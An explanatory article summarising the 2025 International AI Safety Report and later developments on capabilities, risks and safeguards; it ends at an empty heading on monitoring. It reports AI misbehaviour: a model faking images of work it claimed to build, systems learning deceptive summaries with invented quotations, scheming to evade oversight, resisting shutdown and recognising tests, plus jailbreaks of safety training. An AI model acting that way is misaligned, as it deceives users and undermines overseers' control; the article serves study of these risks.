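# The International AI Safety Report of January 2025: Contents and Key Findings

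## Who wrote the report, what it covers and what it said AI could do

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the scientific evidence on what the most advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to limit it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and 96 experts contributed. The UK government published it on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

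The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to support a shared account of the evidence. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a statement from the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, inspired the project. The UK commissioned Bengio and hosted the secretariat at its AI Safety Institute. A preliminary version with 75 contributors, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit. This is the Interim Report, the baseline for the changes described in the January 2025 report.

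The UN, the EU, the OECD and 30 countries, including the US and China, nominated members of an advisory panel. Mila's statement says they nominated all 96 experts, but the list of contributors shows nominations only for the panel. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the UK government's publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says that neither governments nor industry influenced it. Outside reviewers commented on the text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft from industry, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND from civil society. OpenAI, whose models produced most of the headline scores, is not on the list.

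### What counts as general-purpose AI

The report covers general-purpose AI. A model is general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks, and a system is general-purpose if it contains such a model. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system that combines it with an interface and other components. A model that works with only one kind of data can still qualify. AlphaFold-3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, does so because it can perform a range of tasks within biology. General-purpose AI already existed in 2024, unlike artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that would match or beat people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

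The writers left out narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, along with autonomous weapons. They called AI's benefits vast but did not try to weigh them, and they recommended no policies. They said they still disagreed with one another on questions "minor and major" about capabilities and risks.

### What the systems of 2024 could do

Developers make these models in stages. In pre-training, which uses most of the computation, a neural network takes in enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Developers then fine-tune the model with selected examples and feedback. Much of the progress that the *International AI Safety Report* records came from models that had learned during fine-tuning to work through a problem before answering.

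The clearest case is GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without PhD-level knowledge of the field get wrong even with internet access. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and o1-preview scored 70% in September 2024, matching people with a PhD in each question's subject. Scores rose 16 points in the eleven months before the Interim Report and 21 points in the four months after it. Scores also rose on MATH, a collection of word problems ranging from primary school to international competition level, from around 5% for the best systems in 2021 to 94.8% for o1 three years later.

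The same models also made unexpected errors. When researchers added an obviously irrelevant sentence to primary school word problems, o1-preview's accuracy dropped by 17.5%. Models also failed more often on longer problems. A system that gets 98% of its steps right, with each error independent of the last, would solve a 50-step problem about 36% of the time. Real systems' accuracy fell more steeply with length than a constant error rate implies, which partly explains why long tasks were so much harder for them than short ones.

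AI agents are general-purpose systems that carry out long tasks by planning and acting towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Developers typically build one by adding software, called "scaffolding", that lets a model browse websites, run code or hand subtasks to copies of itself. In one evaluation of 77 tasks, from exploiting simple website flaws to training machine learning models, agents completed nearly 40%, about the same as people given 30 minutes per task. On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, the top system's success rate on a high-quality subset rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024.

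The *International AI Safety Report* gives two conflicting accounts of a 2024 study by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues that bears on whether AI could speed up AI research. According to the main text, AI agents beat human engineers on tasks shorter than eight hours and lost on longer ones. According to the caption under the graph, the result depended on the time allowed rather than the length of the task, with agents winning when both sides had two hours or less and people winning when both had eight hours or more. The caption is more believable because the main text has just described the tasks as typically taking an engineer eight hours, which leaves no separate group of short tasks for the agents to win. If the caption is right, agents started quickly but gained less from extra time than people did, which is weaker evidence of skill than winning at every task shorter than eight hours.

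The writers used results like these to list what they believed most experts agreed general-purpose AI could and could not do. It could hold fluent conversations in many languages, write small to medium-sized programs, make images that people struggle to tell from photographs, and solve textbook science problems up to graduate level. It could not do useful robotic work such as household chores, consistently avoid false statements, or independently carry out long projects, such as several days of programming or research.

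### The arithmetic of scaling

Whether those limits would last depended heavily on scaling, which means using more computation and data in training. Training compute, the computation used to train a model, had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The *International AI Safety Report* uses that rate to project models with roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026. Fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 64 in three years and by 128 in three and a half. Over seven years it gives a factor of 16,384, and the report gives a rounder figure of 10,000 for 2030.

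The report also estimated, with less certainty, that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance threefold a year, or 27-fold over three years. Combined with the 64-fold growth in compute, this would be equivalent to using about 1,700 times as much compute by the end of 2026 as in 2023. Most of the fourfold annual growth in compute came from companies buying more chips, since the computing power a dollar could buy grew by a factor of only about 1.35 a year.

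That kind of growth runs into physical and financial limits:

- **Data.** Demand for training text could use up what people have written on the internet by 2030. Images, audio and video would help, and so might text that models generate themselves, though that had worked mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.
- **Chips.** A fabrication plant takes three to five years to build. Even so, one analysis found room for training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, ten times more than the trend requires. Moving information between so many chips might set a lower ceiling.
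- **Capital.** Pre-training alone would cost more than $1 billion for some models by 2027.
- **Energy.** The largest runs of 2030 would draw 1 to 5 gigawatts. A computing provider had already bought a data centre with a supply of 960 megawatts.

The International AI Safety Report concluded that growth at this pace was probably feasible until about 2030 and would likely become infeasible at some point after that. The 100-fold projection for 2026 is hard to check because developers do not always disclose how much compute they use. Estimates of the compute used for GPT-4, the starting point of the comparison, could be wrong by a factor of five, so a measured 100-fold increase could be a true increase of anywhere from 20-fold to 500-fold.

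### Inference scaling and the Chair's note

By late 2024 companies had also begun letting models use more computation on each problem at inference, the stage at which a finished model produces its answers. This is called inference scaling. A model can write a long "chain of thought", intermediate steps in which it breaks the problem down and tries different approaches. It can also produce many answers and pick the best. OpenAI's o1, the leading example of the first method, learned partly from its own chains of thought by analysing which lines of reasoning had led to a correct result.

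Two studies found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation used on a problem. Going from one unit of computation to ten therefore gives about the same improvement as going from ten to a hundred. Falling prices partly offset this growing need for computation. Generating a million words cost about $25 with GPT-3 in 2022 and almost $1 a year later with Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model that performed equally well.

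The report's cut-off date for evidence was 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a one-page Chair's note about them. The model scored well above any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and outperformed many human experts on some of them. It also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio said he had thought out of reach until recently. He took these results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He thought DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, suggested that researchers could reduce the cost of inference scaling.

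Bengio was careful not to conclude too much from the scores, because OpenAI had not yet released o3 and there was no public information on how it handled open-ended work. But in the note he asked readers to treat the report's risk assessments, including those on hacking and biological weapons, as descriptions of a slightly older generation of AI.

### Slow, rapid or extremely rapid

The experts were split on whether more scaling, along with refinements of existing methods, could produce AI that performs at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Those who thought so could point to a strong record. Researchers had found "scaling laws", equations that link the resources used in training to a model's accuracy at predicting the next word, and these had held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute. Scaling had also overcome limits that once looked basic, such as GPT-1's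 frequent failure to write a coherent paragraph.

The *International AI Safety Report* notes that scaling laws are patterns in past data and are not guaranteed to continue. They also forecast average performance, but these forecasts do not show when, or whether, a particular skill will arrive.

The sceptics thought deep learning had flaws that making systems bigger would not fix. They believed the systems relied on memorised patterns and lacked common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world, so further progress might need entirely new ideas. They could cite the trouble models had with irrelevant sentences. They could also cite a model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany, which could not always answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" Some high test scores were also suspect because the answers had been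 in the training data.

Other systems, however, had done well on problems whose solutions they could not have seen, and had reached medal level at international olympiads in mathematics and computer science. A model can memorise the answers to some problems and reason through others, so evidence of memorisation does not settle whether it can reason. Both camps could accept nearly all the test scores, but they disagreed about how far those scores carry over to real work, which is not divided into neat questions with known answers.

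This is why the writers considered slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress all possible, and each had support from expert opinion and evidence. If scaling brings smaller gains and further advances depend on a conceptual breakthrough, progress will be slow, and engineers might need years to make the breakthrough work at scale. If scaling keeps working, progress will be rapid. Inference scaling and AI that helps to build better AI could make progress even faster, although the writers noted that the second effect had received little study. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* had described a similar split among experts eight months earlier, with some thinking a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome. The full report gave no probabilities for the three speeds, so almost any later course of events would have been consistent with it, but its list of things AI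 could not do is much easier to test.

### The list of limits in late 2026

The limit on long projects has changed the most. The best measure is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, built with the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9.

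When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some of that rise came from better scaffolding, including a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for its nearest rivals. In testing before release, the new models also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting the famously long argument in a language that lets a computer verify every step.

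So AI can now carry out long projects independently, but not reliably, since even the best score means failure on more than half of the commissions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The evaluation group METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, to be a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. This partly supports the sceptics of 2024, as progress remains strongest where a machine can mark the answer. But the best score on the freelance projects, which have no such marking scheme, rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, so progress since January 2025 has not been slow, whichever of the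 other two speeds fits it better.

Robotics has also changed since the *International AI Safety Report*, which said that general-purpose AI could plan a robot's movements but not control the robot itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's account of robots under Fable 5.2's control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, the model beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. None of these demonstrations involved ordinary housework, and the report's claim about household tasks has so far held up.

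The remaining limit is that AI could not consistently avoid false statements, so a few clear failures are enough to show that it still applies. One came from the Remote Labor Index. 新智元 reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model it was supposed to have built, and that a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model file and inspecting the geometry. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that falsehoods are harder to catch in a finished piece of work, where checking them takes professional software and someone who knows how to use it.

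## The three categories of risk and the evidence for each

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts 13 risks into three categories. Malicious use risks come from people who use general-purpose AI to cause harm. Malfunction risks are harms that a system causes even though its user intends none. Systemic risks are broader harms to society from widespread deployment, beyond what any single model can do.

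The key findings at the front of the report also divide harms by the state of the evidence, listing some as "already well established" and others for which evidence was gradually emerging. Five of the 13 risks are on neither list.

| Category | Risk | Status in January 2025 | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals | Established | 43% of people in the UK aged 16 and over had seen a deepfake in the past six months |
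| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Neither list | Only 8 of 99 studies of fake news tried to measure its direct effects |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Emerging | State-backed hackers were trying out AI to survey their targets |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Emerging | Models gave better planning help, of uncertain practical use |
| Malfunction | Unreliability | Established | Lawyers submitted briefs citing cases that did not exist |
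| Malfunction | Bias | Established | Models responded differently to African American English |
| Malfunction | Loss of control | Emerging | No system of 2024 was capable of it |
| Systemic | Labour market disruption | Emerging | 24% of US workers used generative AI at least weekly |
| Systemic | Global AI research divide | Neither list | US developers made 56% of notable models in 2023 |
| Systemic | Market concentration and single points of failure | Neither list | Three companies controlled 67% of cloud computing |
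| Systemic | Environmental damage | Neither list | AI caused roughly 0.1–0.28% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions |
| Systemic | Loss of privacy | Established | Models could reveal memorised training data |
| Systemic | Copyright infringement | Neither list | About 60% of popular datasets had wrong or missing licence information |

A harm counted as "established" if it had happened, even if no one knew how often. Reports of deepfake fraud and abuse were common, for example, but there were no reliable statistics, partly because banks and victims often keep incidents private. The key findings also list privacy violations as well established, but according to the privacy chapter, researchers had found no evidence of explicit violations using general-purpose AI. They had shown that models can leak personal data, so "emerging" seems to fit privacy risks better.

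A risk on neither list could still be partly well supported. Market concentration was well documented, but the feared harm, a single flaw disabling banks and hospitals at the same time, was still only a scenario. Similarly, experiments had found AI-written messages about as persuasive as human ones, but some researchers thought the difficulty of reaching a large audience limited campaigns to manipulate opinion, and better writing does not solve that problem.

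### Where the categories overlap

The first two categories are defined by the user's intent and the third by scale, so one risk can fit several definitions. Loss of control is hard to classify for this reason. The report puts it under malfunctions, although one version starts with a person deliberately telling a system to resist interference and ignore later orders. If that person wants to cause harm, this is malicious use. But some AI researchers believe humanity should hand over control to superior AI, and someone acting on that belief would intend the result without seeing it as harm, which fits neither definition. Grouping all these cases together makes sense if the outcome is what matters, but then the category no longer indicates who or what is at fault.

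The report lists privacy under systemic risks, but it belongs in all three categories. An AI medical assistant that leaks a patient's records has malfunctioned, and a stalker who uses AI to track someone across websites is using it maliciously. Fake intimate images of a real person appear under both privacy and fake content, so the 13 risks overlap and cannot simply be added up.

Unlike the report, the EU AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" to general-purpose models with a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as training compute and number of users. A very large model that could help someone make a weapon might therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act but a malicious use risk in the report. Job losses caused by thousands of small AI products would be a systemic risk in the report even if none of the models behind them met the Act's criteria. The *International AI Safety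 Report 2026*, the successor to the 2025 report, keeps the three categories but describes them as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

### Cyber offence

An attacker usually studies a target, finds a weakness, exploits it and then moves deeper into the network. In 2024 general-purpose AI became much better at finding weaknesses in software when it could read the source code. On tasks from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, GPT-4o detected 21% of the vulnerabilities in May and o1 detected 79% in September. A Google AI system also found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which its developers then fixed.

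Breaking into a running system is harder. The attacker starts with little knowledge of how the target works and has to keep guessing and testing, and a single wrong character can make an attempt fail. Researchers measure this skill with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to break into a protected system. On one set, models working without guidance solved no challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. So o1's 79% did not mean it could carry out most of an attack.

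Both kinds of test can overstate or understate what models can do. The models' training data may include the code or published solutions, which would inflate the scores. But the scores usually count a near miss as a failure, even when a moderately skilled person could have completed the task from there.

The International AI Safety Report does not predict whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. According to the report, AI would probably favour attackers if it automated an attack but not the matching defence, or if attackers had the best tools and some defenders did not. Hospitals and electricity substations seem exposed because they adopt new technology slowly. Finding a flaw first does not help a defender much if the repair takes weeks to install, as happened with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software.

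Models have since become much better at carrying out whole attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, includes tests of whether the model can complete an attack from beginning to end, which requires planning, adapting and recovering when a step fails. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results on real software and hardware were more mixed. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" tier. These tests show that AI has become far better at attacking. They do not measure how much it helps defenders, so it is still unclear which side benefits more.

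### Biological and chemical attacks

In 2024 OpenAI raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. Earlier models had not helped people plan significantly better than an internet search did, but o1 sometimes produced better plans than experts with internet access. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. It did not test whether the model helped novices.

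This gap was large because a novice with a good plan still lacks the materials and the laboratory skills. Nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a model's guidance. Some studies defined a novice as any member of the public, and others as someone with a relevant bachelor's degree. The medium rating was therefore good evidence that AI had improved at planning, but much weaker evidence that more people could carry out an attack.

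Outside researchers could not easily determine how much AI models raise the risk of a biological attack. Governments classify much of the evidence on who might attempt one and what holds them back, and international treaties and safety concerns rule out the most direct experiments. Knowledge that could help an attacker also supports medical research, so a model's skill in biology does not by itself show how dangerous it is.

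Developers have since become less confident that their models are of little use to novices. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with only a basic technical background. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) placed the product in its "High" category for biology, which covers meaningful help to novices, but said there was no definitive evidence that the product could provide such help. Both decisions were precautions, taken because the companies' tests could no longer provide reassurance, and neither shows that a novice could succeed.

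### Jobs

One study estimated that the AI systems of the time could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, where fewer jobs consist mainly of mental work. "Affect" includes making workers more productive, so these figures are not forecasts of job losses. Customer service agents, for example, became 14% more productive on average with AI. Employers then need fewer agents, unless cheaper service increases demand enough to keep them all employed.

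There was some early evidence of harm. A study of an online labour market found that, within four months of its release, ChatGPT had cut writing job postings by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Freelance clients can stop hiring quickly, so this market may have reacted sooner than most. Among firms using AI, 27% said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those reported an increase.

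Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others did not expect any sudden change. They disagreed partly about how capable AI would become and partly about how fast businesses would adopt it. US workers had taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, but one study found that automation would be cost-effective for businesses in only 23% of the visual tasks that computer vision could potentially do. The harm to individuals was clearer, since people who lose their jobs can earn 5–30% less for as long as 20 years, even after finding new work.

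The best later evidence comes from US payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide job losses from AI. But since November 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

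It is less clear that AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google attributed the original findings to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. They also found that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of it began before generative AI was widely used.

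Evidence from France is less direct. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms in early 2026, and Genre and Parpais reported that the firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect. The 2025 report warned of more trouble if AI agents became able to complete long projects. They have only recently begun to do so, so employment figures from mid-2026 may provide little evidence about that scenario.

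### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen passively, when people leave important decisions to AI and stop checking its decisions. They may trust the system too much, find it too fast or complex to follow, or fear that competitors who check less will overtake them. The system may be working as designed, so passive loss of control looks more like a systemic risk than a malfunction. Researchers had studied the passive form very little.

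Most of the debate is about active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. This can happen only if the system has the capabilities to undermine control and uses them to do so.

The International AI Safety Report lists ten capabilities that might help an AI system undermine human control, including deception, hacking and the ability to copy itself. Nobody knew which combination would be enough, and the answer would depend on the safeguards around the system. One organisation that tested o1 reported that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight.

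A person could instruct a system to use such capabilities, but most researchers were more worried about misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers and users. One cause is faulty feedback. In one study, people had limited time to judge a system's summaries, and it learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, often with invented quotations. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded one for picking up a coin in a video game, and it learned to go to where the coin had been. When they moved the coin, it still went to the old spot.

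Mistakes like these are very different from resisting human control. The argument connecting them is that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid oversight, because an overseer can interrupt it and interruption makes most goals harder to achieve. This would be true even if nobody gave the system a wish to survive. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Some mathematical models support this reasoning, suggesting that, for sufficiently capable systems that pursue goals, most ways of generalising from training would lead to behaviour that undermines control or seeks power.

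The International AI Safety Report criticises some of the main models for treating all ways of generalising as equally likely. Suppose that training could give a system any of 100 goals, and that 90 of them would lead it to resist control. The chance of resistance is 90% only if training is equally likely to produce each goal. Developers design training to favour some goals over others, so the real figure could be far lower, or higher if faulty feedback favours goals that lead to resistance. It is also unclear what a "goal" means for a general-purpose AI model, and nobody can observe one directly. The objection weakens the claim that resistance is likely, but a capable system with the wrong goal would still have a reason to avoid oversight.

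Experts agreed that the systems of 2024 could not pose a meaningful risk of active loss of control. Some found loss of control implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. According to the report, the necessary capabilities were unlikely to arrive in that time unless progress was extremely rapid. Experts also disagreed about how bad the outcome would be. Some thought it could lead to human extinction, but the report points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

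The agreement about existing systems is now much less reassuring. The United Nations' independent scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real incident in the summer of 2026 (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, 2026). The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control AI agents. Because people did stop it, the incident does not meet the 2025 report's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

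### Open-weight models and marginal risk

All three categories of risk depend partly on how developers release their models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3. Open release fits well with what the Interim Report called a "cross-cutting risk factor", a condition that contributes to several risks. People with harmful aims can remove a downloaded model's safeguards or retrain it for their own purposes. If the model has a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. The developer also cannot recall the model, since even the very large Llama 3.1 405B fits on a USB stick.

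Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model more deeply and find flaws that its developer missed, and people who can't afford to train a model can adapt one to their own language or profession. The effect of open release on market concentration is uncertain. Free models help small companies build products, but they can make a large company's technology the industry standard and let that company use other people's improvements for free.

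By January 2025, there was broad agreement that these risks should be judged by marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing alternatives already pose. Marginal risk varies by type of harm. Chatbots from 2023 seemed to add little to the risk of biological weapons, because people using them found relevant information at about the same rate as people with only the internet. But several studies found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had significantly increased the creation of sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

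Assessing only marginal risk can miss how risk accumulates when developers release one model after another. If each release adds 5% to the risk posed by the previous one, every step looks small, but ten releases increase the risk by 63%. The International AI Safety Report therefore says that companies or regulators should first decide how much total risk is tolerable and hold each release to that fixed limit.

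## Techniques for managing risk and their limits

Developers can do a lot to reduce these risks, but the *International AI Safety Report* found that many of the best methods have serious limitations. None provides the numerical risk estimates or guarantees found in other safety-critical fields. Some nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor's operator to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set limit. The public can see how much risk the regulator has accepted, and outside experts can check the calculation. In January 2025 nobody could estimate and limit the risks of general-purpose AI in this way, or even guarantee that a particular system would never do a particular thing.

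### Why the risk is hard to quantify

People use general-purpose AI for a huge range of purposes, many of which its developers never anticipated, whereas a reactor does one job in a building designed for it. Any estimate of the risk therefore depends on assumptions about use, such as how often people will ask for medical advice and in which languages. Developers can only guess at these, and they cannot test a model in every situation. Models that handle images and sound as well as text can fail in even more ways.

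Developers also understand little about how their models work inside. Engineers can work out how the failure of one part of a reactor would affect the rest because they designed each part, but a model's abilities come mainly from training. The International AI Safety Report likens a model more to a growing brain than to an aeroplane. Developers usually can't investigate why a model produced a strange output, as programmers can when a search engine returns a strange result.

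AI agents make risk harder to manage because people have fewer chances to catch mistakes. A programmer can read a chatbot's code before running it, but an agent both writes and runs the code. Agents are also attractive because less supervision makes work faster and cheaper.

Some researchers argue that testing could never show that an advanced agent is safe if it can plan far ahead and tell a test from real use, because it might behave well only during tests. By 2026 this was a practical concern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

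### Finding and measuring a risk

A company developing a chat assistant first has to identify the risks. "The assistant may make things up" is too vague to test, so the *International AI Safety Report* gives a more specific example, that the assistant may invent a polling station when someone asks where to vote. To think of that, the company has to know that people will ask AI about elections, which is one reason to involve users early. AI developers mostly built the model first and tested it afterwards, whereas established industries look for hazards while they are still designing a product.

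The company then has to assess how likely and how severe the harm is. It could start with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. It could also bring in a red team, people who attack the system to expose failures and adapt their attacks to what they find. A field test would show how the assistant performs in ordinary use, and a study over several years might show whether it had affected elections.

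Most of this testing consists of spot checks. If the assistant answers 500 questions about polling stations without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million voters asking one question each would get about 6,000 wrong answers. The calculation assumes that the 500 questions are a random sample of what voters will ask, but test conditions always differ somewhat from real use.

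Small changes in the wording of a question can also greatly change a model's score. Exam results may not carry over to real work. A model can pass the bar exam and still be unable to write an effective legal brief. Red teams find problems that benchmarks miss, but a weakness they fail to find may still be common. Users got around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release.

Outside evaluators could catch some of what a company misses, but in 2024 some had only a few days to test a new model before its release, and many could only enter prompts and read the answers. Such limited access makes it hard to find dangerous skills in a model that refuses dangerous requests, so evaluators need a version that has not been trained to refuse. Companies sometimes provided one, but they generally had little incentive to do so.

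Access has improved since then. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, it worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it did neither.

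In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their conclusion is only mildly reassuring, because an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

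Anthropic shared much more non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Once a company has assessed a risk, it has to decide whether to accept it. Some developers commit in advance to adding protections if a model reaches a particular dangerous capability. Tests can partly measure capabilities, but the risk also depends on who uses the model and what protections it has. Training compute is easier to measure but is an unreliable guide to risk. A limit on the risk itself would be closer to what nuclear regulators use, but it would require risk estimates that nobody can yet make. Even in 2026, Anthropic expressed its main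 claims about risk in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

### Training the model to behave better

If the assistant invents polling stations, the company can let it look up answers in a database, which makes such mistakes less common. The company can also change the model's general behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.

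The weakness of this method is that people reward answers that seem good to them, so training can make a model's mistakes harder to spot, as it did with the convincing but inaccurate summaries. Chatbots also tend strongly to agree with users' stated opinions.

AI might be able to help the people doing the rating. In a method called debate, a model argues with itself over the answer to a hard question, and a person decides which side is right. Experiments found that this can help people identify correct answers. Early evidence also suggested that debate could improve training, but only on a simple reading comprehension task. Results for other tasks, such as mathematics problems, were mixed. Nobody had yet used the method to train a general-purpose AI system.

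Human feedback also leaves a model vulnerable to deliberate misuse. Developers therefore use adversarial training, in which they collect inputs that make the model fail and train it to handle them properly. This makes the model only somewhat more robust, because developers need examples to train on and there are far too many possible inputs to search. In January 2025, attackers could still get around the safeguards of the best models with moderate effort.

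Responding quickly to new attacks may work better than trying to anticipate them all. In one study, after a single example of an attack, a system defended against more than 95% of attacks of the same kind. The result is promising, but the developer still has to notice the first attack, and the figure does not cover other kinds of attack.

Developers have also become better at finding weaknesses themselves, which gives them a chance to fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic runs a "bug bounty", which pays people to report ways past its safeguards, and it aimed to build a method that could match the hundreds of participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it had compared with bounties on its biological weapons filters. But the comparison cannot show how many weaknesses both the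 system and the participants missed.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It often only suppresses the knowledge, so a model may appear to lack a skill that later resurfaces.

Some researchers are trying to design AI with a mathematical guarantee of safety. They would specify which outcomes are unacceptable and build a "world model" that predicts the outcome of each possible action. A separate program would block any action predicted to have an unacceptable outcome. The guarantee would depend on how accurate the predictions were, and as of January 2025 nobody had made the approach work for general-purpose AI.

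### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs by studying its internal workings. It might help the company tell whether training has fixed the assistant's habit of inventing polling stations or has only hidden it in the situations the company tested. Asking the assistant for an explanation is easier, but the answer can be misleading.

By late 2024 researchers could automatically find patterns inside a model that matched recognisable concepts, such as a particular person or an error in computer code. They could also change a model's behaviour by editing its internals, but this generally worked only for very specific behaviours and tended to have side effects. It was unclear whether interpretability could ever support a guarantee, partly because models spread information across many artificial neurons.

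Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made this change by December 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model has proved difficult, but Anthropic's researchers have had more success translating models' internal activity into text. The company already uses monitors based on such tools, although the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

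### Monitoring and layers of protection

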